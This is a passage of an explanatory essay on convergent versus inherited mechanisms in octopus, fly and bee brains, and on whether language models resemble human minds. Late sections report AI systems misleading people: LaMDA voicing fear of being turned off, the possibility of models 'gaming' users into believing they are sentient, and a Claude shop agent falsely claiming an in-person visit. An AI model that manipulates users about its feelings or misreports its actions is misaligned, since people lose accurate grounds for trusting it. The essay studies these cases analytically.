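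The piece they mapped was roughly a ten-thousandth of the lobe. The same wiring patterns appeared in a smaller sample from another part of the lobe, and recordings from all five of its subdivisions agree with the general scheme, so the map is probably representative of the basic circuit. The team has since studied the complex cells in the same tissue. *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe* (2025) puts the number of these cells at about 400,000 and describes them as varied in shape.

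#### Likenesses to other memory circuits

Researchers often compare the vertical lobe with the mammalian hippocampus and with the mushroom body, a learning centre in the insect brain. The similarities are in how the cells are arranged, how the connections work and which genes are active.

| Feature of the vertical lobe | Where something similar occurs | Kind of likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs spread over many small cells, which converge on fewer output cells | Mushroom body | Layout |
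| Incoming fibres contact a series of cells as they pass | Mushroom body and hippocampus | Layout |
| Fibres have large endings on one type of cell and small endings on another, probably inhibitory type | One pathway in the hippocampus, the mossy fibres | Layout at a finer scale |
| Connections strengthen because the incoming fibre releases more of its signal, without the NMDA receptors that many other connections need | Mossy fibres | Working of the connection |
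| Serotonin helps strengthen connections | The sea slug *Aplysia* | Molecular |
| Amacrine cells have distinctive gene activity | Some mushroom-body cells in flies | Molecular |

The octopus and insect circuits are less alike in layout than they first appear. In a fly's mushroom body, a typical cell in the middle layer combines about six inputs, so it can respond to a particular mixture of smells. A simple amacrine cell in the octopus has only one input, so it cannot detect a combination on its own. Bidel and colleagues suggest that several hundred of these cells work together in a bundle to do what one more complicated cell does elsewhere. If so, octopuses and insects may perform a similar computation with different mechanisms. But the electron microscope shows only where the cells connect, so finding out what a bundle computes would require recording its activity.

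The molecular similarities do not all have the same origin. Octopuses and *Aplysia* are both molluscs and probably inherited their use of serotonin in learning. The similarity between octopus and fly cells is harder to interpret. Some researchers suggest that mushroom bodies and similar structures in other invertebrates have a common origin, but cells can also evolve to use the same genes independently. Even if octopuses and flies inherited these cells from a common ancestor, that ancestor may have lived after their branch split from ours, so the similarity might not connect octopus memory with our own.

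Comparison with mammals is a better test of separate origin. *Cephalopod Behavior* concludes that long-term potentiation in cephalopods parallels that in mammals, although the circuits evolved very differently. The similarity may exist because there are few other good ways to store an association, or because nerve cells of any ancestry easily strengthen active connections.

### An old molecule in a separately evolved brain

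Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen extended the comparison to emotion and social life in 2018, when they gave octopuses MDMA (ecstasy). MDMA makes people more sociable, partly by acting on the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior in Octopus* reports that the octopus version of this protein has kept the site where MDMA binds. This site is very probably homologous in octopuses and people.

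In the behavioural test, an octopus could move among three chambers. One side chamber held an object and the other held a male octopus inside a perforated container. Four octopuses spent more time near the other animal after taking MDMA than before. Dölen told BrainFacts that octopuses must therefore have all the brain circuitry needed to be social, even though they normally live alone.

The experiment is too weak to support this. In a commentary on the study, Amodio, Fiorito and colleagues (2019) point out that no octopuses received a placebo between the two trials, so repeated testing could have caused the change. Three of the four had already met the same male in an earlier experiment. Those three might have lost interest in him during the first day and regained it overnight, or learned that a caged octopus was no threat. Edsinger and Dölen also reused data from the earlier experiment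 as the "before" measurement for those three, without saying so in the paper.

The octopuses on MDMA also touched the container with the undersides of their bodies, which the researchers interpreted as a social response. Amodio and colleagues reply that octopuses often explore objects this way.

The finding about the transporter does not depend on any of this. But a shared molecule does not necessarily have the same psychological role in two brains that evolved separately. Bidel and colleagues propose a circuit for the vertical lobe in which serotonin helps an octopus learn from punishment.

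## What do insects show when the circuit itself can be read?

Researchers have mapped part of the wiring of the octopus's vertical lobe, but nobody has recorded those cells while an octopus chooses what to attack. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, researchers have traced the wiring of a small circuit that gives the fly its sense of direction, observed its cells' activity, and altered that activity to see what the fly does. Studying this circuit has settled a question that the fly's behaviour left open.

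In the usual experiment, a fly with its head fixed walks on a ball floating on air. A screen around the fly shows a bright vertical bar, which moves as the fly turns, much as the sun would. Flies often keep the bar at an arbitrary angle, say 50 degrees to the left, for hundreds of body lengths. If the experimenter suddenly shifts the bar, the fly tends to turn until the bar is back at the old angle. In *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025) housed flies in such a set-up for two weeks or more. Flies often picked one direction, covered tens to hundreds of metres along it over days to weeks, and resumed it in the morning.

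A fly could do this by turning until the image of the bar falls on a particular part of its eye, without estimating which way it is facing. Or it could instead keep an internal estimate of its heading, compare that with a stored heading, and turn to reduce the difference. Both processes would produce the same correction when the bar moves.

### A compass in the fly's brain

*Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (Seelig and Jayaraman, 2015) describes nerve cells that act as a compass in the fly's brain. Seelig and Jayaraman engineered the cells to glow when active. The cells' branches fill a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain, and only one stretch of this ring was bright at any moment. As the fly turned, this bump of activity moved round the ring in step with a bar that served as a visual landmark.

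Several results suggest that the bump is more than a response to the bar it follows. There was still only one bump when the fly saw two identical bars or a scene with many shapes, and in the scene with many shapes it was about as wide as before (85 degrees against 82). In complete darkness the bump still moved as the fly turned, though errors built up, and when the fly stood still the bump kept its position, sometimes for more than 30 seconds. The fly's brain therefore holds an estimate of heading that does not depend on what the fly can see at that moment.

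Landmarks usually take priority when the two kinds of information conflict. When Seelig and Jayaraman made the scene turn faster or slower than the fly did, the bump mostly followed the scene.

### How a ring attractor works

Theorists had proposed a circuit of this kind decades earlier to explain similar cells in rats. They called it a ring attractor, a network whose activity settles into a single bump that can form anywhere on a ring.

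Imagine a circle of cells, each standing for one direction. Cells for similar directions excite each other, and cells for very different directions inhibit each other. In the simple version that Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, analysed, the strength of the connection between two cells is

*W* = *J*ᵢ + *J*ₑ cos(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂),

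where *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the two cells' directions, *J*ᵢ is a negative number that spreads inhibition round the whole ring, and *J*ₑ sets how much the connection depends on direction. If *J*ᵢ is −2 and *J*ₑ is 4, cells 45 degrees apart excite each other with a strength of 0.8, cells 90 degrees apart inhibit each other with a strength of 2, and cells on opposite sides inhibit each other with a strength of 6. A few active neighbours can then keep one another going while they silence the rest of the ring, so a single bump survives without any outside signal.

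The bump also has to move when the fly turns. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, recorded the cells that move it. Each cell receives activity from one position on the ring and sends it back to a neighbouring position, clockwise for half of the cells and anticlockwise for the other half. A left turn excites one half more and a right turn excites the other, so the bump moves in the matching direction. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017) reports that flies need these cells to keep track of their heading in the dark, and that stimulating the cells shifts the bump predictably.

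Because small errors add up, landmarks have to correct the estimate. Cells that respond to visual features inhibit the compass cells, and experience adjusts these connections so that a familiar view favours the correct position of the bump. The Transmitter's *Completely new learning mechanism drives navigation in fruit flies* describes a December 2025 preprint that identifies one way this happens. When a compass cell and a visual cell are active together, a third type of cell releases a chemical called octopamine onto the visual input, which changes the connection between the first two cells.

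Noorman and colleagues found no sign in several flies that the bump slips towards a handful of preferred positions, which theorists had expected because the fly has so few compass cells. They also showed mathematically that even a very small network can hold a bump at any angle if its connections have exactly the right strengths. In their model, a network of six cells has three suitable values of the connection strength *J*ₑ. However, small networks tolerate less noise and less error in their tuning than larger ones.

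### Moving the bump and tracing the wires

Seelig and Jayaraman had only watched the compass cells, so the bump might have been a copy of activity produced elsewhere. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this by making the cells respond to light. In the dark, they used a laser to create an artificial bump where they chose, and the natural bump faded away. When they stopped the stimulation, the artificial bump remained, either staying in place for several seconds or drifting slowly to neighbouring positions. If the cells had only been copying activity from elsewhere, the natural bump should have come back.

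The slow drift also helped identify the type of network. In a circuit where the most active cell silences all the others, the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away. Gradual drift requires neighbouring cells to support each other, as they do in a ring attractor.

But replacing the bump did not significantly change the flies' behaviour. The experiment shows that these cells maintain the estimate of heading, but leaves open whether the fly steers by it. There is better evidence on that point in *Innate visual attraction before, during and after escape from adverse substrates*, which reports that flies with a disrupted compass can still walk straight towards a bar but can no longer hold an arbitrary angle to one. Holding an arbitrary angle therefore needs the compass and walking straight towards the bar does not, although the two behaviours look like versions of the same skill.

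Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021) then examined the wiring in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*. A connectome is a wiring map, like the partial one of the octopus's vertical lobe. The central complex, the region that contains the compass, has about 3,000 cells. The researchers found that the compass cells belong to a network of loops much like the one theorists had imagined, with visual pathways leading in and steering pathways leading out.

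Their map came from one female fly and omits some kinds of connection, such as the electrical junctions through which some cells communicate. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that separate reconstructions of this wiring can differ about as much as individual flies do, enough to make circuit models trained on them fail. The general layout is therefore more reliable than the exact strength of any connection, though the case for a ring attractor also rests on the recordings and on Kim's artificial bumps.

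### Where the goal is, and what happens when it moves

A compass indicates only where the fly is facing. To hold a course, the fly also needs a signal for the direction it is trying to keep. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found such a signal in a group of cells called FC2, which also carry a bump of activity.

While a fly was holding a course, the researchers suddenly shifted the bar by 90 degrees and kept it there for two seconds. The compass bump moved by about 90 degrees, as it should when the fly's apparent heading changes. The FC2 bump, on average, stayed where it was. The researchers analysed trials in which the fly then turned back to its old course, which suggests its goal had not changed.

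They then used a laser to place the FC2 bump at one of two positions, about half the width of the structure apart. If the bump's position sets the goal, the fly's headings for the two positions should differ by roughly 180 degrees. Sixteen flies switched between headings that differed by 166 degrees on average. Control flies without the light-sensitive protein did not make this switch.

The actual headings varied from fly to fly, even when the laser hit the same place. This makes sense if the goal is a direction on the fly's own compass, because the compass offset differs between flies. When the bar is straight ahead, the compass bump might sit at the top of the ring in one fly and at the bottom in another. FC2 activity is therefore not simply a command to turn left or right.

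Another set of cells, called PFL3, receives both signals and turns the difference into steering. Mussells Pires and colleagues modelled the activity of each one as

*f*(cos(*H* − *H*₀) + *d* cos(*G* − *G*₀)),

where *H* is the fly's heading, *G* is its goal, *H*₀ and *G*₀ are the directions that excite that cell most, *d* is the relative strength of the goal signal, and *f* converts the total input into a firing rate. The formula fitted their recordings closely.

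Thinking of the signals as arrows makes it easier to see why this produces the correct turn. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) describes one group of PFL3 cells as receiving a copy of the heading arrow rotated 67.5 degrees to the right, and another group as receiving a copy rotated 67.5 degrees to the left. Each group adds the goal arrow to its copy. The closer the two arrows are in direction, the longer their sum, and the group with the longer sum determines the turn. A related cell type, PFL2, receives a copy that points backwards. If every arrow has a length of 1, the sums are as follows.

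| Where the fly is facing | Right-turning PFL3 | Left-turning PFL3 | PFL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0 |
| 30° left of the goal | 1.89 | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| 90° left of the goal | 1.96 | 0.39 | 1.41 |
| Directly away from the goal | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2 |

The last row shows a weakness of steering with PFL3 alone. When the fly is facing directly away from its goal, the left and right signals cancel, so it could get stuck. Motors that hold a device at a set angle have the same problem. Yet Westeinde and colleagues found that flies turn quickly in this position. PFL2 cells are most active there, and when the researchers switched these cells on artificially, the flies slowed down and turned, often in an unpredictable direction. Any turn unbalances the PFL3 signals, which can then steer the fly toward its goal.

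Mussells Pires and colleagues also tested the effect of silencing some of the steering cells. They trained flies to remember the direction of a wind, then switched the wind off and rotated the virtual scene by 180 degrees. Normal flies usually turned back to the remembered direction. Flies with a silenced compass could still face into the wind while it was blowing but did not return to its direction afterwards. In other flies, the researchers silenced about 10 of the 24 PFL3 cells. On average, these flies could hold 0.5 to 1.3 fewer of the six directions tested, a small effect that matched the model's prediction for a partial loss.

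These experiments show that a fly compares an estimate of its heading with a separate signal for the heading it is aiming for, which nobody could have established by watching it walk. They rule out the idea that the fly holds its course only by keeping an image on one part of its eye.

### How much of a goal the fly has

The fly's circuit has a part for each element of a goal: FC2 cells carry the target, compass cells carry the current state, and PFL3 cells compare the two. A thermostat has these elements too. Westeinde and colleagues compare the circuit to a servomechanism, a device that continually corrects its own error. The fly's goal clearly satisfies the weak reading.

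It does more than a household thermostat in some respects, because the fly can learn a new target, as in the wind experiment, and the target can change with the situation. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* reports that when flies track a plume of scent, FC2 activity indicates the direction of the plume's edge before the fly returns to it. According to Rockefeller University's *Flies use directional memory to track a scent*, FC2 activity matches the fly's current direction while the fly is inside the plume. When the researchers silenced the FC2 cells, flies could not get back to the scent.

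The goal is still only an angle. Mussells Pires and colleagues note that their tasks required a fly to choose a direction, but not to know how far to go. The strong reading also requires a fly to find a new way to make progress when turning and walking fail, and there is no evidence that flies do this.

It is also unclear where the goal is stored. The FC2 bump sometimes drifted while the fly's longer-term course seemed unchanged, so these cells may pass on a target that the brain stores elsewhere, perhaps in the strengths of connections. Another open problem is how the circuit avoids having two goals at once. Stimulating one group of FC2 cells reduced activity in the others, which might mean that goals compete until one wins. *How the fly holds a single goal* (2026) argues instead for normalisation, in which the circuit scales activity across the whole population.

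### The same compass in rats and locusts

Rats have cells that fire when the animal faces a particular direction, whatever it is doing. Like the fly's compass, these head-direction cells follow landmarks when there are any and keep working in the dark by tracking the animal's own movements. Both systems clearly solve the same problem, probably by a similar computation.

It is harder to say whether flies and rats share a mechanism, because the rat's circuit is large and spread over several brain regions. In 2017, the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* reported that nobody had definitive evidence of where ring attractor cells might lie in the rat brain. In 2024, Noorman and colleagues wrote that researchers had still not been able to measure the pattern of connections between mammalian head-direction cells, though they could say that the cells' combined activity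 moves along something like a ring, as the theory predicts.

Physics allows few workable designs for eyes, and tracking heading comes closer to that case than most mental abilities do. Directions form a circle, an animal can face only one way at a time, and its estimate of its heading must persist in the dark but change with every turn. A ring attractor meets all these demands, so it is reasonable to expect separate lineages to converge on one, although nobody has shown that it is the only kind of circuit that would work.

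The demands of tracking heading don't fully determine the wiring, even among insects. In *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020) compared the homologous compass circuits of fruit flies and desert locusts. The circuits are connected differently, particularly in their pattern of inhibition. Computer models of both worked as ring attractors, but the fly model responded faster to turns and the locust model tolerated noise better. If homologous circuits can differ this much, a rat's circuit might be built very differently and still perform the same computation.

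### Is the central complex homologous to part of our own brain?

In 2013 Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth proposed that the common ancestor of insects and vertebrates already had a simple circuit for choosing what to do, and that both groups inherited it along with nerve cells and genes. They argued that the insect central complex corresponds to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain that help to select and start actions. Both develop from comparable regions of the embryo, guided by related genes. Both combine inhibitory cells with cells that release dopamine, and damage to either can disturb movement.

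They called the relationship deep homology, and the evidence for shared genes fits that term well. That evidence is weaker support for an inherited circuit, just as *Pax-6* is weak evidence for an inherited camera eye. Inhibitory cells and dopamine are also common in many kinds of nervous systems, so finding both in two places is not very surprising.

Many lineages that branch off between insects and vertebrates on the family tree, including most molluscs and the close invertebrate relatives of vertebrates, have no generally accepted counterpart to either structure. If the ancestor had such a circuit, many of its descendants must have lost it or changed it beyond recognition. That is possible, since several of these lineages have quite simple nervous systems, but having to assume so many losses or changes makes separate origins look at least as likely.

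The compass does not support the proposal either, because mammals' best-known head-direction cells are in parts of the thalamus and cortex, outside the basal ganglia. Even if Strausfeld and Hirth are right about an ancient circuit for selecting actions, the fly's compass and the rat's are probably still convergent.

The evidence for homology is much stronger among insects. *A projectome of the bumblebee central complex* describes a head-direction circuit in bees much like the fly's, and *Distinct evolutionary trajectories of two integration centres* identifies likely counterparts of the compass cells in butterflies. Findings from flies are therefore good evidence about the circuitry a bee starts with.

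### Do bees have maps?

Honeybees forage over several kilometres and find their way home partly by path integration, adding up their own movements to keep a running estimate of the distance and direction to the hive. Researchers disagree about whether bees also have a cognitive map, a representation of how places lie relative to one another. Such a map would be a world model closer to the strong reading, because a bee could use it to work out routes it had never flown.

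A bee could find a new shortcut without a mental map. Suppose it has learned that one feeder is 300 metres east of the hive and another is 400 metres north. If it stores both as distances and directions from the hive, it can subtract one from the other to get the direct route from the first feeder to the second, which is 500 metres at about 37 degrees west of north. It wouldn't need to know anything about the land in between.

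Researchers therefore catch bees and carry them in the dark to a new place. The bees cannot track this journey by path integration, because they have not moved under their own power. In 1986 James Gould reported that bees moved this way flew straight towards a feeder they had learned to reach from elsewhere. Fred Dyer later found that bees did so from a site with a wide view but not from a quarry, where they could not see familiar landmarks. This suggested that Gould's bees had recognised something on the horizon.

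James Cheeseman and colleagues tried to settle the matter in 2014. They caught honeybees about to fly home from a feeder, kept them under anaesthetic for six hours, and released them somewhere else. The anaesthetic had slowed the bees' internal clocks, so they misjudged direction from the sun. Tracked by radar, the bees first flew the course that would have taken them home from the feeder, but with an error caused by the slowed clock. They then changed course and reached the hive about as well as bees with normal clocks. The researchers concluded that the bees relied on a map for this later part of the flight, since neither the sun nor path integration could explain it.

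Allen Cheung and a dozen other researchers replied that the bees could have relied on remembered views. A bee that has seen the skyline around its hive might fly in whichever direction makes the skyline look more like the one it remembers, and a slow clock would not affect this. Cheeseman's team answered that a map was still the best explanation of the whole pattern of flights. The critics seem right about the logic, because the experiment interfered with the bees' use of the sun but did not change the landscape. Finding out whether the skyline at those release sites contained enough information to guide a bee home would still require measuring what a bee could see there.

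Barbara Webb, one of the critics, set out the alternative more fully in *The internal maps of insects* in 2019. In her basic model, an insect has path integration, stored distances and directions to important places, and memories of views. It does not need to know which places are near each other or to link the views to the stored distances and directions. Webb argues that this accounts for a wide range of behaviour, including many shortcuts, but accepts that some experiments may point to something more like a map.

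Research on flies makes her model more plausible by showing that insects have a compass and a way to steer towards a stored angle, but it does not rule out a richer map in bees. Nobody has recorded from a bee's brain while the bee finds its way home after being displaced, so the dispute still depends on what bees do and what they could have seen. Tests for maps in language models, discussed in a later section, face a similar problem when they rely only on correct answers.

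### Bumblebees that roll balls

Bumblebees can solve problems that seem unlike any they meet in nature. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues trained bees to roll a small ball to the centre of a platform for sugar water. Other bees watched a trained bee do this three times. The trained bee always moved the farthest of three balls, because the researchers had glued the other two down. When the observers were tested with all the balls free to move, they mostly rolled the nearest one, even when it was a different colour from the ball they had seen used.

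Exact copying cannot explain this, since the observers chose a different ball and a shorter route. Loukola and colleagues also moved the ball with a hidden magnet, so that some bees saw it travel to the centre without another bee moving it. These bees did better than bees that had seen no movement, but not as well as those that had watched a live or model bee. The observers had evidently learned from the ball's movement as well as from the other bee.

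The bees may have represented the result, a ball in the centre, and found an easier way to achieve it. That would be a goal on the weak reading, and perhaps a step towards the strong one. A simpler explanation is that watching made balls attractive to the bees, that they had learned to associate a ball nearing the centre with sugar, and that they started with the nearest ball because they reached it first. In 2022 Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues reported that bumblebees also roll balls without any reward, so rolling a ball may be less foreign to them than it appears.

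A harder task hasn't settled the question either. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that took two steps to open, with food only after the second. None of the bees without a trained demonstrator learned to open it, but some that had watched one did. Learning an unrewarded first step is impressive, but a process like the one in Lind's model, where a step gains value from what follows it, might explain why the bees kept performing that step once they had seen the whole sequence.

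Researchers could learn more from the ball task by moving the rewarded spot or blocking the direct path. If bees then took the ball to the right place without further training, a represented target would explain their behavior better than a learned attraction to balls. Researchers could then look in the bee's brain for activity that stays fixed on the target while the ball moves, as FC2 activity stayed fixed when the bar jumped, and test whether shifting that activity changes where the bee takes the ball.

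## Is the likeness between language models and people inherited, convergent or copied?

In Sober's example, students resemble each other because they had the same teacher. A language model could likewise resemble people without being related to them, because it has learned from the writing of millions of people. Here people are the teachers rather than fellow students, but a teacher's state can be evidence about a student's in much the same way. Whether this justifies an inference from human minds to models depends on what the teaching passes on. A student who watches a teacher do long division may learn the method, but one who sees only the answers may memorise them or find another method that gives the same results.

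Human text includes answers and written-out working, but not the brain activity that produced them. Pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text, rewards good predictions however the network arrives at them. A network can therefore acquire a human way of thinking from text only indirectly, where something like it is the easiest way to predict what people write.

### What text can pass on besides words

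Language models learn some of the structure of human concepts from text. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that models trained only to predict text form representations of concepts that can be used to predict human judgements and that resemble patterns of human brain activity. According to *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), larger models rate word meanings more like people do on most dimensions, but not on emotion or animacy (whether a thing is alive). When models were compared with human brain activity, larger ones were no closer to people on emotion or causality, and the biggest difference was on animacy. The researchers suggest that size helps less where a concept depends on feeling, on interpreting agents or on how events cause one another.

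Both studies examine how concepts relate to one another. Two systems can share these relations and still process them differently, just as octopus and vertebrate eyes process the same scene differently.

Text can also carry information that no reader would notice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told one language model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers, and it sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. Their mathematical account assumed that both models had started from the same random weights. In that case, a training step that brings the second model's outputs closer to the first's also tends to move its weights in the first model's direction.

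*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that subliminal learning does not require the teacher and student models to share starting weights, training text, size or architecture. If it required shared starting weights, it would have no bearing on people, since a brain and a network never start from the same weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student may pick up both the teacher's trait and related ones.

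These experiments don't justify concluding that human text carries hidden traces of how brains work, because the teachers were all language models and they passed on preferences rather than mechanisms. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* also attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

The computational linguist Philip Resnik compares language models to aliens who come to Earth, learn to produce language by reading everything people have ever written, and have brains we can examine. He doubts that language models tell us much about how people process language. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to him and other critics, argues that models and people are likely to arrive at similar mechanisms, though convergence might be possible in theory and still not happen. The aliens' fluency would not show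 whether they process language as we do, so we would have to examine their brains to find out.

### The mimicry argument

A system might also resemble people because people respond to the resemblance. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) build an argument about AI on this possibility in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. In their account, mimicry involves a model (the thing copied, not a language model), a mimic and a receiver. The model has a visible feature, S1, that normally indicates another feature, F. The mimic has a visible feature, S2, that resembles S1. This is mimicry because S2 is best explained by how receivers, who treat S1 as a sign of F, react to the resemblance, and not by the mimic's having F.

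| Mimic | Model | Visible feature (S1 and S2) | Hidden feature (F) | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher snake | Rattlesnake | Shaking the tail in dry brush | A venomous bite | Predators |
| Talking toy | English speakers | The sound "hello" | An intention to greet | A child |
| ChatGPT | People who write | "The capital of California is Sacramento" | Knowing that it is | The user |

Mimicry in this sense requires that a receiver's reaction explain the resemblance, so copying alone is not enough. Someone who steps where another person stepped to cross a stream with dry feet is copying, but nobody's reaction explains why. The receiver does not have to be fooled, since parrot owners know that they are not listening to a person.

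When a person writes that Sacramento is the capital of California, the sentence is good evidence that they know it. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that the same sentence from ChatGPT does not by itself support this inference, because pretraining only reinforces matches with human text. If that text named a city other than the actual capital, ChatGPT would give the city in the text.

That test does not distinguish ChatGPT from every person, however. Someone who has never been to California also learned its capital from other people's words, and would get it wrong if those people had. The difference must be that the person's answer comes from a belief. Schwitzgebel and Pober contrast ChatGPT with a child who hears "blicket" in the presence of a blicket and repeats it. The child copies the sound, but says it because she has understood what it refers to. A language model's training history does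 not settle whether the model has an internal state that functions as such a belief, which is a question about its mechanism.

Schwitzgebel and Pober are concerned mainly with consciousness, and they conclude only that if an AI system is a mimic, behaviour that would indicate consciousness in a person is not enough to infer it in the system. They do not conclude that the system lacks consciousness. A mimic can have F, just as a parrot that copies its group's call usually does belong to the group. But anyone who thinks a mimic has F needs separate evidence for it, or an argument that the mimic could not produce S2 without it.

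Schwitzgebel and Pober are less cautious than Sober about reasoning from our own case to aliens. They argue that humans would be inexplicably lucky to be the only conscious species among all those in the universe with complex goals, communication and cooperation. They would therefore assume by default that such aliens are conscious, but not that mimics are, because something else may explain a mimic's behaviour. On this view, a system's history affects what we are entitled to believe about it, even if it doesn't affect what the system is. The argument from luck is much less help in showing that aliens share our mechanisms. An alien could be conscious and still plan or remember in a way no human does, so Sober's caution still applies to mechanisms.

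### Systems trained on signs of feeling

The argument is strongest for states whose outward signs people have written about a great deal. Andrews and Birch discuss one case in their 2023 essay *To know if we’ve created sentient AI, we first need to understand animal sentience*. Google's LaMDA system told the engineer Blake Lemoine that it had "a very deep fear of being turned off", and Lemoine came to believe that it was sentient, meaning able to feel. Andrews and Birch point out that LaMDA's training data contained plenty of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable. They say we should expect "a form of gaming" from such a system, even if it intends nothing (quoted in YFile, York University's news site, 2023).

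*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that nobody supposes an animal learned to behave as if in pain by imitating creatures in pain, whereas a language model acquired its version of that behaviour through such imitation. A dog's yelp may or may not be homologous with a human cry of pain, but the dog did not copy it from us.

Andrews and Birch also imagine a model that keeps returning to its own feelings whatever anyone asks it. A system that feels nothing could still try to convince users that it is sentient, because doing so could serve many objectives, according to an extract published by LSE (2023).

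Sometimes F is plainly missing. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), the philosopher Henry Shevlin recounts how Anthropic had a version of Claude run a vending business in its offices. Although the model had no body, it claimed to have visited an address in person and planned to deliver goods to customers in a blue blazer and a red tie. Copying what people who run shops say is enough to explain these statements.

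Schwitzgebel and Pober grant that post-training complicates their account of mimicry. People who score a model's answers are receivers in their sense, so rewarding the answers people like increases the pressure towards mimicry. Rewards for being correct or reaching a goal work against that pressure. If an automatic checker rewards a model whenever its program runs properly, resemblance to human programs no longer explains why training kept that behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Pober still hold that mimicry from pretraining is the main reason models produce text we can interpret. This seems right about the language a model uses in its answers, but less convincing about its success on tasks where a checker scored the result.

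### Does copying well require the real thing?

One reply to the mimicry argument is that a good enough copy may need the capacity it copies. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept part of this. They say that when the receiver is demanding, the obvious way to act reliably as if one had long-term memory is to have it. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a conversation by looking up every reply in a stored list, but nobody could build it because the list would be too long. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. Most of these are nonsense, but even the sensible ones vastly outnumber the weights in any network. A language model therefore has to rely largely on procedures that each work for many cases.

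Some of those procedures might amount to reasoning. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that "predict the next token" covers many different tasks. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" means doing a sum, and finishing a sentence that begins "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man" means drawing a conclusion. A network that gets better at predicting such text may do so by learning arithmetic or logic.

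A language model may also learn shortcuts. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who is due to operate on his son says, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models kept giving this answer when people changed the riddle so that the mother died. The familiar wording evidently triggered the familiar reply. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with a mistake people make when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many say two, without noticing that it was Noah's ark. A few copied answers do not show that a model cannot reason, any more than this mistake shows that people cannot.

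Copying therefore requires the real capacity only where shortcuts fail. The constraint argument applies here too, because the need for the capacity depends on how many other ways there are to produce the behaviour. A model has few ways to solve an unfamiliar sum with three-digit numbers without some kind of arithmetic, but many ways to name the capital of California.

#### Origins and mechanisms

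A second reply is that explaining where a behaviour came from does not settle how it works. Natural selection explains why people can count, and nobody takes that as evidence that they can't. Grzankowski and colleagues, who include Shevlin, argue that an explanation from training can make a mental explanation unnecessary only if the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the explanation from training is the better one.

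Explaining a model's output by its training often doesn't rule out reasoning, since the model may have learned to reason *by* learning to predict text. The explanation from training also fits almost any output, right or wrong, so it predicts very little. Suppose a model passes a test about what a character in a story falsely believes. If it can represent beliefs, it should pass other tests of the same ability, and researchers can check whether it does. The fact that it learned to predict text doesn't indicate whether it will pass them.

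They concede that consciousness is a different case. Training on human reports of experience plausibly explains in full why a model produces such reports, and this competes with the explanation that the model has experiences. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* distinguishes this argument from the common complaint that a model is "just" multiplying matrices. That complaint redescribes what the system is doing now at a lower level, just as we can describe what people do in terms of nerve cells. An account of the model's history is a stronger objection to attributing a mental state, because it may identify a cause that would have produced the same words without that state.

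The mimicry argument seems stronger against claims that a language model has feelings than against claims that it can do arithmetic. To get new sums right, the network must have some way of working them out, but as far as anyone knows, it doesn't have to be sad to write convincingly about sadness.

*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) makes the more sweeping reply that objections to a behaviourally perfect mimic all appeal to properties no observation could reveal, such as subjective experience or an inner grasp of meaning. That may be true of some older thought experiments, but it doesn't apply to Schwitzgebel and Pober's doubt, which comes from the documented ways developers train these systems.

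### A claim of convergence between brains and models

Researchers can avoid relying on what a model writes by comparing its internal organisation with the brain's. The human brain supports language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning with largely separate networks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models also separate these four domains.

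The team used 46 tasks made of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then scored each neuron, meaning one unit in the step that transforms each list of numbers separately, by the formula

score = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) × *g*,

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the neuron's activity on the original problem and on its altered version, and *g* is how much a small rise in that activity would favour the right answer. A neuron with activity of 3 on one version and 1 on the other, and a *g* of 0.2, scores 0.4. A neuron scores zero if it does not register the change in the problem, or if it registers the change but has no effect on the answer.

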